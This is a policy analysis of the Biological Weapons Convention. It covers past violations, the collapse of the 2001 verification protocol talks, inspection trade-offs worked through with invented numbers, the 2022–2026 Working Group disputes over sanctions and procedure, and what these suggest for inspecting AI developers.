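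American officials said that all three were defensive and therefore legal. The treaty allows defensive research, but its ban on weapons and delivery devices contains no clear exception for test models, and some arms control lawyers thought the bomb had crossed the line. American analysts would probably not have accepted the same explanation for a similar bomb found in Iran. The episode was much less serious than the Soviet programme, because there is no sign that the United States was preparing to use such weapons. But it was journalists who exposed it, and nothing in the American returns had hinted at it to other governments. The news came weeks after Washington had rejected a protocol meant to close this kind of gap.

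Russia's largest complaint, which began with its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, was that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had paid for equipment and safety improvements there through a programme that began in the 1990s to secure weapons and dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. The US and Ukrainian governments said the laboratories did public health work.

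Russia used both of the treaty's procedures. Under Article V, it called a formal meeting of the parties, held in Geneva in September 2022. The only earlier meeting of this kind, in 1997, dealt with a Cuban claim that an American aircraft had released crop pests. In Geneva, the American and Ukrainian delegations answered Russia's questions at length, and most of the governments that spoke did not support the accusation. But because the parties work by consensus, they could not agree on a conclusion, and Russia said its questions remained open.

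In October Russia took the complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had used before. It proposed that the council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even if no member had a veto. No independent body has examined the laboratories under the treaty, but no good evidence has emerged that they worked on weapons.

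The accusation resurfaced in June 2026, this time from the U.S. government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, claimed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) that officials had covered up American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. She alleged risky research and poor oversight, but not that the laboratories made weapons.

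The declassified pages contained little evidence. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found that they mentioned neither 120 laboratories nor American funding. The Pandora Report described them as four slides, two of which came from a Russian disinformation briefing. The Russian state outlet Sputnik nevertheless welcomed them as confirmation in *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026). Ukraine again denied breaching the treaty.

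Gabbard's claim also contradicted the U.S. government's compliance report of April 2025. In it, the State Department wrote, with the concurrence of Gabbard's office, that the United States was being transparent about its support for foreign laboratories.

Russia's complaint shows the harm a hostile state can do with full rights in a treaty, since diplomats spent months on an accusation that served Russia's war propaganda. Excluding Russia might not have reduced the harm, because it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and had already raised the laboratories there in March 2022. At the Geneva meeting, Russia at least had to put its questions in writing and listen to the answers in front of other governments. A staff with authority to visit the laboratories might have settled the matter, and an innocent country could have wanted that as much as its accuser.

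### What the record proves

A declaration can expose a secret programme only if the officials who write it make a mistake or decide to confess. Every large case came out in some other way. A deadly anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk and the defectors Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek exposed the Soviet programme, and inspectors entered Iraq because it had lost the Gulf War. South Africa, a party to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s, and much of what the public knows about it comes from hearings and court cases after apartheid ended.

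The returns were useful mainly to people who already had other information. The U.S. Department of State, in all four of its country assessments, compares the state's returns with what American intelligence agencies believe. An omission alone does not prove a weapons programme, as the undeclared American projects show.

People who distrust treaties without inspectors, including the R Street Institute, take the Soviet case as proof that membership gives cheats cover. Soviet diplomats could point to the treaty whenever anyone asked. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators in March 2026 that agreements without verification, enforcement or the will to confront cheating offer only "the illusion of security" (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). He was speaking about arms control in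 general, but the Soviet programme fits the warning well.

The cover that the treaty gave the Soviet programme was far from complete. The United States questioned the Soviet Union within a year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak and publicly accused it in 1984. Western governments underestimated the programme until 1989, but they might have done so even without a treaty, because the Soviet Union hid most of its military research. The argument that the treaty provided cover is most convincing for diplomacy, because once Moscow had promised not to make the weapons, other governments had a reason to accept a convenient explanation and avoid a confrontation that might have endangered nuclear talks.

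Defenders of the treaty argue instead that the ban constrained this same programme. Because biological weapons were illegal, the Soviet Union had to hide them inside a civilian organisation and could not openly threaten anyone with them or sell them to allies. The secrecy was expensive, and it meant that every scientist who left the programme had something valuable to reveal. After Pasechnik left and described the work, American and British leaders could ask Gorbachev about a broken promise instead of objecting to a legal weapon. Yeltsin's decree went further than anything the Soviet leadership had admitted, though it probably did not end all the work. Today, all four accused states deny having biological weapons, and none defends a right to them.

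This reading has problems too. Governments hide weapons for military reasons, such as keeping enemies from preparing vaccines or other defences, and the Soviet Union had kept its biological work secret long before 1972. Russia's law against disclosing the old programme could reflect shame about a broken promise or a wish to protect a programme that still exists. Shame also did not end the Soviet programme, which lasted seventeen years after the treaty took effect and lost its protection only when the Soviet state collapsed.

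Choosing between the two readings would require knowing what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaty, which the record cannot show. The treaty came at almost the same time as two other changes. The American renunciation of 1969 had removed one Soviet reason for having biological weapons, and new methods of genetic engineering were making them look more promising to Soviet scientists. The programme might have grown in the 1970s under any legal rules, but it might also have been larger if Soviet commanders had been free to test and deploy the weapons openly.

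The known cases are also a poor sample. They include only violators that were caught, and a state that hid its programme successfully counts as compliant. A government that considered a programme but decided against it because of the treaty would also leave little evidence, since officials rarely publish plans they have dropped. With so few cases, one more of either kind could change the conclusion. Critics can reasonably use the Soviet programme to show that a determined state can sign a treaty, file declarations and cheat for years, but it is much weaker evidence of how many other states the treaty held back.

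## Why did the negotiations on a verification protocol fail?

The Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many governments that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) needed more than unverified declarations. In the 1990s these governments tried to add a protocol to the treaty, with inspections and an organisation to carry them out. The talks ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. People who followed the talks closely disagree about whether Russia, China, Iran and others would have blocked it anyway.

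### From VEREX to a draft

At the 1991 review conference several governments wanted to start negotiating at once. The United States blocked them, arguing that no international body could verify a ban on germ weapons. The parties settled for a technical study by government experts, known as VEREX, which ran from 1992 to 1993. The experts assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to on-site inspection, and reported that some could help strengthen the convention, especially in combination. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, dismissed their findings as "vague and inconclusive" in *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004).

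American policy changed under President Clinton. His administration also doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but thought more openness might deter some violations. In September 1994 a special conference of the parties created the Ad Hoc Group, open to every party, to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" and to draft a legally binding text. The group worked by consensus, and about 55 states participated actively.

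The talks began in 1995. From 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which square brackets marked any wording that a delegation had not accepted, and by early 2001 about 1,400 brackets remained. The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had been consulting delegations privately since July 2000, according to Brugger's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. On 30 March 2001 he released a 210-page "composite text" that offered a compromise on every open question, and he told the delegates that it was supposed to make all of them unhappy.

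### How the draft would have worked

Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes a new organisation of about 250 staff, overseen by an Executive Council of 51 member states. Its three main tools would have been compulsory declarations, visits and investigations.

Under the protocol, each state would first have declared any offensive programme it had run since 1946 and its recent defensive work. Every April it would then have declared its most relevant sites, including all laboratories with the highest level of containment, some vaccine plants and other large production sites, and sites that did certain kinds of work with listed germs and toxins. Laboratories one level down would have counted only if they were larger than 100 square metres and had, for example, made vaccines or genetically modified a listed agent (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The Composite Protocol Text*, 2001).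 States would have summarised their whole biodefence programme but given details only of the larger sites. A government that failed to file could have lost its vote and its access to other countries' declarations, so failing to file would have had worse consequences than it does under the confidence-building measures.

The organisation could have made up to 120 visits a year, with between half and three-quarters going to declared sites chosen at random. The more sites a country declared, the more visits it could expect, up to seven a year. Plants making ordinary drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt for at least the first few years. The host would have had two weeks' notice, and the visiting team would have had no more than four people. The host would have operated the cameras itself and decided how much the visitors saw.

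A separate procedure would have dealt with doubtful declarations. If Britain had thought that Iran had left a vaccine plant out of its declaration, Iran could have chosen between a loose process of consultation and a stricter one with deadlines. Under the stricter process, Iran would have had 30 days to answer in writing, followed by a meeting if the answer did not settle the matter. The organisation's director-general could then have suggested that Iran offer a visit. If Iran had not done so within 21 days, the council could have ordered one. Jenni Rissanen, who followed the talks for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, notes in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001) that without consensus this order would have required a two-thirds vote.

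For a suspected breach of the convention itself, a state could have asked for a challenge investigation. The voting rule depended on what had happened and where:

| Subject of the request | What the council would have had to do |
|---|---|
| A suspect facility | Start it by a simple majority |
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's territory | Nothing; three-quarters could stop it |
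| Alleged use on another state's territory | Nothing; a simple majority could stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Nothing; two-thirds could stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Start it by a simple majority |

If these rules had existed in 1979, the United States would have needed a majority of the council to approve an investigation of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. That is a high bar, but the Soviet Union could not have blocked the request alone, whereas it had a veto in the Security Council.

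Up to 25 people could have carried out a facility investigation, arriving with as little as 12 hours' notice. The state under investigation would have had to let them into the site within 108 hours of that notice, and they could have stayed for 84 hours. The state could have covered sensitive equipment, refused sampling and made the final decision on where they went. If it restricted access, it was supposed to find another way to show that it was complying.

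### The American objections

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the draft protocol "even with changes". In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put biodefence and business secrets at risk.

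Mahley first pointed to the number of places where somebody could make a biological weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention was the usual model for the protocol, and it works partly because few factories make the main ingredients of chemical weapons. Those factories need recognisable equipment, so an undeclared one looks suspicious. Mahley said that almost any biological site of some size could be diverted to weapons work, and that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. States would declare an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most of the visits would also go to countries with large, open biotechnology industries, and these countries were the least likely to cheat.

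Mahley said the visits would have "almost no chance" of finding anything useful at a site doing weapons work, yet could harm a legitimate one. A factory's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its layout can reveal why it is more efficient than its rivals. If the owner hid this information, a competitor or a hostile government might claim that the owner was hiding weapons work.

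Biodefence raised a similar difficulty. The United States had the largest programme that any participant had described. Declaring all of it would expose sensitive work, but exempting the smaller sites, as the draft did, would let a cheating state hide prohibited work there.

A senior official in Washington said that American agencies had agreed on 37 objections to the draft biological weapons protocol and that it had "zero benefits" (Kellerhals, 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*). Ambassador Mahley was less sweeping, telling reporters in Geneva that challenge investigations might have "some value" if they could be directed at particularly suspicious places, but not as the draft arranged them (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

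The United States had some evidence for its doubts. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, was an American delegate to the talks until 1999. His paper *An Impractical Protocol* describes mock inspections that the United States carried out between 1994 and 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites. The inspectors did not know the sites beforehand, and after routine visits to perfectly legal sites they were less confident of compliance than when they arrived. Vaccine production looks much like weapons production until somebody fills a weapon. Laboratories also keep poor central records of their germs, so honest mistakes in a declaration can look like lies. In these trials, only investigations of specific allegations of weapons use gave clear results.

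### The reply from Bradford

Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, led a University of Bradford project that had supplied the negotiators with papers for years. Within weeks, the project published a rebuttal, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, in which Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) argued that Mahley was judging the draft by a standard its drafters had never set. They said the draft was meant to make countries more open and so build confidence over time. It should therefore be compared with the convention alone, which offers patchy declarations and no right to visit anything.

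They also disputed Mahley's numbers. The draft covered only the most relevant sites, not every site that somebody might misuse. National surveys suggested 30 to 50 declarable sites in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 in the five Nordic countries together. If countries declared 2,500 sites worldwide, random visits would reach 3.6% of them a year. The United States supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which the comparable rates planned in 2000 were 8% for one class of chemical plant and about 0.1% for a much larger class.

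American delegates had themselves weakened the draft by persuading the others to reduce the number of biodefence and production sites that states had to declare, and now complained that the declarations would be incomplete. In 1994 the United States had proposed compulsory declarations and short-notice visits, and in 1998 it had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. Its position was inconsistent, but that does not mean it was wrong about inspections.

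On secrecy, Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the host controlled what visitors saw and that no declaration had to reveal a weakness in a country's defences. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) concluded that if even these mild visits might expose secret biodefence work, as the Americans feared, they might expose secret weapons work too. Mahley could answer that a guilty government would prepare for a visit more carefully than a drug company would. But American biodefence sites would have prepared carefully as well, so it is hard to see why visits would threaten them and not a weapons programme.

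The Bradford case also has a weakness. Pearson and colleagues thought that a state planning to cheat would probably not join the protocol, for fear of exposure. Other governments would have learned something from its refusal, but the most worrying states would have stayed outside while inspectors spent their time on countries with nothing to hide.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how far each side was right. All the numbers in it are invented, except for the 3.6% rate of visits, which comes from Pearson and colleagues. Suppose that states have declared 1,000 sites where someone could make biological weapons, and that five of them are doing so. A visit raises suspicion at 80% of the illicit sites. It also raises suspicion, wrongly, at 10% of the legal ones. If inspectors visited every site once, the results would be:

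| | Illicit sites | Legal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors become suspicious | 4 | about 100 |
| Inspectors find nothing wrong | 1 | about 895 |

The inspectors would miss only one violator, but about 96% of their suspicions would be false because legal sites far outnumber violators. This is the strongest part of the American objection. A hundred innocent companies and laboratories would have to clear their names, and some governments would exploit the accusations.

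At a rate of 3.6%, the inspectors would visit 36 sites a year. They would wrongly suspect three or four a year and correctly suspect a violator about once every seven years. Zelicoff wanted a system that was more likely than not to catch a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapon. Random visits would take about 24 years to reach that standard for a government with a single illicit site.

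The drafters wanted to deter such work by making governments less sure that they could hide it. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in the bulletin cited above on secrecy, described the aim as increasing "uncertainty within any government" that was considering a forbidden programme. On the same figures, a government with one illicit site would have about a 25% chance of arousing suspicion over ten years. If it needed five sites, the chance that inspectors would suspect at least one would be about 77%. That risk might dissuade a government that was only half convinced it needed the weapons.

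Inspectors would also have wrongly suspected about 36 legal sites over the same ten years, so suspicion would not be proof. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would help, since about a quarter of the sites that failed both would be illicit, up from 4% after the first. Good intelligence would help more. If analysts could narrow the search to 20 sites, four of them illicit, about two-thirds of the inspectors' suspicions would be correct. That supports Mahley's preference for targeted investigations over random visits. It also supports the drafters, because declarations would help analysts choose which sites to put on the short list.

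The value of a visit depends on the gap between the 80% and the 10%. If violators used their two weeks' notice to clean up, and visits then raised suspicion at only 10% of illicit sites, the same rate as at legal sites, inspectors would learn nothing from a visit. Mahley believed this was close to the truth. Pearson and colleagues pointed to experience with other inspections, which had settled some doubts and strengthened others. The American trials could not resolve the disagreement because they seem to have taken place only at legal sites, so they could measure how often inspectors suspect a legal site but not how often they would detect an illicit one.

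The calculation also assumes that the illicit sites are on the list. A government could leave a secret laboratory off its declaration, and random visits would never reach it. Under the draft, failing to declare a relevant site would itself break the rules. A critic with a satellite photograph would only have to show that a site met the criteria, which is easier than showing what its owners intended. But a laboratory smaller than 100 square metres could escape even this rule, and Ward points out that one room may be enough to make a militarily useful amount of a germ.

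### What Russia, Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted

Ward blames the failure on the 1994 mandate. Western governments wanted talks about compliance, but accepted two more subjects to get consensus. Ward calls the resulting mandate a set of "Trojan horses". Russia insisted on defining the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries with which China sided, insisted on Article X, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

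Russia proposed to define more than a dozen terms. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed to set amounts of each germ that a laboratory could hold without raising questions. Under the BWC, whether a stock of germs is legal depends on its purpose, so a permitted amount would have let weapons scientists work legally with stocks below the limit. The limit would also have meant little in practice, since bacteria multiply. Russia also wanted to stop investigations of suspicious outbreaks and to exclude evidence from defectors, the kind of evidence that had exposed the Soviet programme. Ward infers that Russia was protecting a programme that still existed, but embarrassment about the Soviet one could explain some of the same positions.

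Iran, China, India and Pakistan led the campaign against Western export controls. Their main target was the Australia Group, about 30 countries that coordinate their controls on equipment and materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Under proposals in the draft text, a supplier would have had to license an export once the buyer promised to use it peacefully. A buyer who was refused could have appealed to a panel of experts, whose decision would have been binding. The proposals would also have required existing groups such as the Australia Group to disband.

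The four countries could cite Article X, but Article III of the same treaty forbids helping anyone make biological weapons. A supplier that suspected a buyer would have had to either show the panel its intelligence or make the sale. Italy asked the sponsors whether they would let an international body overturn their own refusals in a case that affected their security.

Beyond this shared campaign, the four wanted different things:

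- Iran said there would be no protocol unless the dispute over exports was resolved. It also wanted the protocol to take effect only after 50 listed states with advanced biotechnology had ratified it, which would have given each of them a way to delay it. Iran's ambassador said that earlier promises to bring in states outside the chemical treaty, an apparent reference to Israel, had come to nothing.
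- China wanted free trade in biological goods among the protocol's members and an end to "discriminatory" controls. It joined Russia in opposing investigations of outbreaks. It also wanted declarations of past programmes to go back to 1925, so that they would cover Japan's germ warfare in China.
- Pakistan asked for the right to refuse a challenge investigation on grounds of national security, which would have made such investigations voluntary.
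- India, like Iran, China and Pakistan, wanted compulsory consultations before any challenge investigation. It was quieter than they were in the spring of 2001 and did not join their call to go back to the rolling text.

Ward does not mention North Korea. Ward suspects that Iran wanted Western equipment for a weapons programme and that China may have wanted the same, but admits that their reasons for resisting investigations were "obscure". Some demands looked more like bargaining over aid. In 1999, for example, the Non-Aligned Movement proposed that technical assistance visits take priority over random ones, which could have left no random visits in a busy year.

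Tóth's text gave these states little of what they wanted. It defined biological weapons and peaceful purposes in the convention's words. States would have reported on their export controls and could have consulted about them, but the Australia Group would have survived.

### Who was responsible?

The United States ended the talks. After Mahley's speech, most delegations saw no point in finishing a protocol without the United States. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few states had expected Washington to reject the negotiations as well as the draft. The session closed on 17 August without an agreed report. According to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, the delegates could not agree on whether to blame the United States in it.

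The review conference opened on 19 November, weeks after someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, named countries that Washington suspected of cheating and said the protocol would have given such states a "stamp of approval". *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) replied that the United States had not used the procedures it already had for questioning those countries. On the last day the American delegation surprised its own allies by proposing to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The United States did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022.

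It is much less clear whether the talks would have succeeded without the American rejection. Ward thinks they would have failed anyway. On 4 May China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had asked to return to the rolling text, and under the consensus rule any of them could have blocked Tóth's version. At the end of that session Tóth reported that positions on export controls were still "very far apart".

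Rissanen saw more progress in the same weeks. By the end of the session, the critics were in practice discussing Tóth's text, and about forty countries supported it as the basis for a deal. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen 2001) reported that by late July the number was about fifty, nearly every country taking part. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Ward had left the delegation in February, before Tóth released the text.

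But accepting a text as the basis for negotiation is much easier than signing it. Rissanen also reported a suspicion that a few states had endorsed the text only because they expected the Americans to reject it. Iran offered to negotiate seriously on the text the day after Mahley's speech, but by then the offer carried no risk. Australia regretted the American decision but said the fate of the talks had depended on much more, and mentioned countries that wanted weaker inspections or an end to export controls.

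American officials also disagree about their own government's position. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, answered that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Mahley wrote in 2010 that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, and that their agencies had criticised other countries' ideas without working out any of their own. Dando and Whitby (2024), who both belonged to the Bradford project, quote Mahley's admission in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* as evidence that Washington never properly tested its claim that nothing would work.

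A protocol by the end of 2001 therefore looks possible but unlikely. Iran and China would have had to give up their main demand on exports within weeks, after defending it for six years. The American rejection meant that they never had to choose between dropping the demand and blocking the protocol, and it let them blame Washington for the failure. Ward is persuasive about the demands but less so in clearing the United States of blame, since it might have forced that choice by accepting the text and leaving the objectors to block it in public.

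### Inspecting AI developers

Zelicoff explained that other arms control treaties were easier to verify because they limited things that inspectors could count, see, measure or recognise as unnatural. A limit on large training runs would meet that test better than a ban on germ weapons does. Only a few sites in each country could host the largest runs, and inspectors could visit all of them, so neither part of Mahley's "twice-removed randomness" would apply.

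The advantage disappears when a rule depends on purpose. A team that trains a model to find weaknesses in software may intend to repair them or attack them, and its work would look much the same to an inspector either way. If thousands of companies did this work and very few had bad intentions, inspectors would face false alarms like those in the invented example. They would have the same problem when searching for a hidden copy of a finished model.

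Mahley's worry about business secrets would be at least as serious for AI. A developer may get more out of its chips than its rivals do because of how it arranges them and schedules its training, and a visitor who saw the model weights could try to steal them. Tóth's solution was to let the host decide what visitors saw, which protects a dishonest company as much as an honest one. AI inspectors would need a narrower question, such as whether a training run stayed below an agreed size, and a way to answer it without seeing everything else.

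Negotiators would probably also face another dispute over exports, this time about chips rather than fermenters, as China's complaints in Geneva in 2024 suggest. If a mandate covered both AI inspections and access to chips, China could hold up the inspections until it got the chips, much as Iran tried to do with biological equipment. Leaving chips out would simplify the talks but give China less reason to join them.

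Governments could at least test how well inspections work before they argue about a treaty. After the American rejection, the September 2001 editorial proposed that countries run voluntary practice visits together. AI developers could hold such visits now at their own data centres, and some should include a planted violation. The inspectors would then learn how many real breaches they miss, which the American trials of the 1990s apparently never measured.

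## What happens when hostile and sanctioned states share the table?

In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to discuss verification again, 21 years after the protocol talks collapsed. They created a Working Group, open to all parties, to strengthen the treaty, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and was still pressing its accusations about laboratories there. The group's record since then is a good test of how hostile states behave when each has a veto.

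The BWC Working Group's mandate, reprinted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), was to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", in seven areas. These range from verification and yearly declarations to peaceful cooperation and help for a country under biological attack. The group also had to recommend how to set up two new bodies, called mechanisms, one to advise the parties on science and the other to promote the cooperation promised in Article X of the treaty. It had 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, and its report goes to the next review conference, in 2027.

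The mandate also requires the group to work by consensus, as the protocol negotiators did, but the stakes were lower than in 2001. The parties expected the 2027 conference to go no further on verification than setting up another group to discuss it.

### Russia's procedural objections

The parties also hold a short annual meeting to deal with money, membership and the treaty's small support unit. In December 2023 the meeting could not adopt its rules of procedure or its programme of work, and BWPP reported that it held no general debate. Russia had objected to the role of observers, arguing that they should not criticise member states in official proceedings or documents, and had complained about comments by NATO and the European Union.

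In 2024 none of the three regional groups would nominate anyone to chair the Biological Weapons Convention's meeting of states parties. A Bulgarian ambassador eventually agreed to chair it solely to get a report adopted. The parties used about 25 minutes of the 18 hours of meeting time they had paid for, according to CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024).

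Russia raised the same objection at the BWC meeting on 15 December 2025. The chair suspended the meeting for 20 minutes to look for a compromise, but the talks took 90. Delegates returned to learn that the meeting would deal only with procedure, and it closed that afternoon instead of running for three days. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) noted that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia. The official report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) records only that there was no consensus.

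Russia did more damage in the Working Group. In December 2024 the group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, proposed a special conference to set up the two mechanisms in 2025, without waiting for agreement on everything else. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reported that Russia stopped the talks on the evening of 12 December, while delegates were still negotiating. Under the mandate, the group adopts its report "at the completion of its work". Russia now read this as covering the mechanisms too, so they would have to wait until the group had finished all seven topics.

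Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, disagreed with that reading. Meyer told the delegates the next morning that he had expected to find the devil in the details, but "it found its way in this very room". CBW Events printed the whole speech in *Fifth Session closure* (2024).

Iran also wanted the parties to agree on everything at once, but for a substantive reason. It feared that other countries would take the parts they liked and lose interest in the rest. Negotiators can bargain over a stated concern like this, but they can do much less when a state raises a new reading of the rules on the second-to-last night.

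Russia blames the United States for the treaty's weakness. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said that Washington had blocked a binding instrument since 2001, and listed Russia's own proposals, including a scientific advisory committee. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Russia holding up a science mechanism that was nearly ready. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described Russia's conduct in 2023 as part of a campaign to undermine the international system against biological weapons. Russia also used the observer argument in November 2024, when it forced the annual meeting on conventional weapons to proceed informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024).

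But Russia has not used its veto to end the process. Each annual meeting has agreed on dates for the following year, which Russia could have blocked. The 2025 meeting approved three more sessions of the Working Group. Russia either wants something from the talks or doesn't want to be blamed for ending them, and both give other governments some leverage.

### The draft in August 2026

Meyer's staff colour-coded the draft report, using green for text with formal agreement and yellow for text agreed only in private consultations. About half the draft was green in December 2025. By the end of the next session, in February 2026, about 75% was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That share was 93.5% when the August session closed.

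One of the last paragraphs delegates agreed on concerned the yearly declarations. Russia was still pressing its proposal on military laboratories abroad, while others preferred voluntary steps such as inviting foreign experts to visit. Peru drafted a compromise. At lunchtime on the last day, Iran and the United States, which had been at war that year, both asked for more time to study it. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) recounts Meyer's joke that at these meetings "we can have agreement between USA and Iran". The delegates accepted a revised version that afternoon.

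This is evidence that enemies can negotiate in the same room, though the percentage makes the draft look closer to completion than it was. It measures the amount of text, and the delegates had left the hardest parts until last, including trade restrictions, the powers of the annual meeting and the use of consensus in the new bodies. Agreement on green text is also provisional. Meyer warned on 20 August that he had "no doubt" delegations would reopen some of it in December, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

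Western diplomats usually name Russia and Iran as the obstacles, and CBW Events agrees that those two had raised most of the recent objections. In August, however, the United States was alone on several points. It objected to letting donors outside the treaty, such as the EU, pay into a fund for cooperation, and it refused wording on fair geographical and gender representation among scientific experts. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists that China promotes. China had already dropped the word "endorse" and said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

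China bargained over wording but did not hold up the meetings. North Korea has the same veto as every other state, but it does not appear in CBW Events' accounts of the 2026 sessions. Of the four states, only Russia has repeatedly blocked procedure.

The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the delegates by video that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The outcome was still unknown that day. Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding", because governments would not repeat four years of work.

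### Do sanctions break the promise of cooperation?

Sanctioned states use the diplomatic term "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval. In the BWC talks, the dispute over these measures also covers export controls. Ali Bahreini, Iran's ambassador in Geneva, told the December 2025 meeting that such measures were "clearly incompatible with the obligations under Article X". Bahreini (2025) said that states imposing them had to lift them without delay, and that the new cooperation mechanism should have the power to identify and address them.

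In August 2026 Meyer asked India and Norway to find wording that both sides could accept. According to the United Nations transcript, India later told the closing meeting who had taken part in the small group: the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other.

The arguments over single words make more sense once it is clear what each side feared:

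- India and Norway proposed that the mechanism's advisory group, which every party could join, should discuss "opportunities and obstacles". Australia preferred "challenges", which implies that nobody is to blame. Cuba, Belarus and Iran were willing to use both words.
- The advisory group would publish a factual report on cooperation. Iran wanted the text to say that it "will" do so. The United States wanted "may", because a regular report could become a regular list of complaints about American sanctions.
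- China and Iran wanted national rules on transfers to be consistent with Article X in particular. Iran also wanted to mention export control regimes by name. France replied that a rule consistent with the whole convention must be consistent with Article X as well.

Tunisia pointed out that transfers also fall under Article III, the ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. The United States proposed a new paragraph saying that national controls on transfers "are important to prevent the proliferation of biological weapons". Belarus asked who would decide which controls served that purpose.

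In this debate, Russia proposed shorter, more general wording, and the United States supported it. China and Iran objected, even though Russian and Iranian ministers had met the week before and promised closer cooperation on the Biological Weapons Convention.

Bahreini's legal claim goes too far. Under Article X, states promise the "fullest possible" exchange, which leaves room for refusals, and governments did not give up the right to impose sanctions over a war or a nuclear programme by joining the BWC. The practical complaint is stronger, because American sanctions on Iran exempt most medicines and medical supplies, but banks often refuse the payments for fear of a fine. A factual report could help by separating the purchases that governments meant to stop from those that banks stopped out of caution.

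By the end of the August session, the delegates had agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions, after basing it on statements from earlier review conferences. They accepted one of its two subparagraphs and left the other open. In September, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still described transfer controls as deeply contested.

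The drafters of an AI safety arrangement could avoid much of this argument by listing exactly what members will share, such as published test methods or warnings about incidents, instead of promising cooperation in general terms. Iran would find that less attractive than Article X, but it would know what it would receive.

### An AI system to verify the convention

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was surprising because the United States had argued for two decades that nobody could verify the treaty. The Kremlin soon welcomed the idea and said Russia was ready to take part.

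American officials presented the proposal in Geneva on 15 December 2025, at an event alongside the annual meeting. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department attended, which CBW Events took as a sign of political interest, but many aspects remained unresolved. The same day, Russia's objections shut down the meeting where governments could have discussed the proposal formally.

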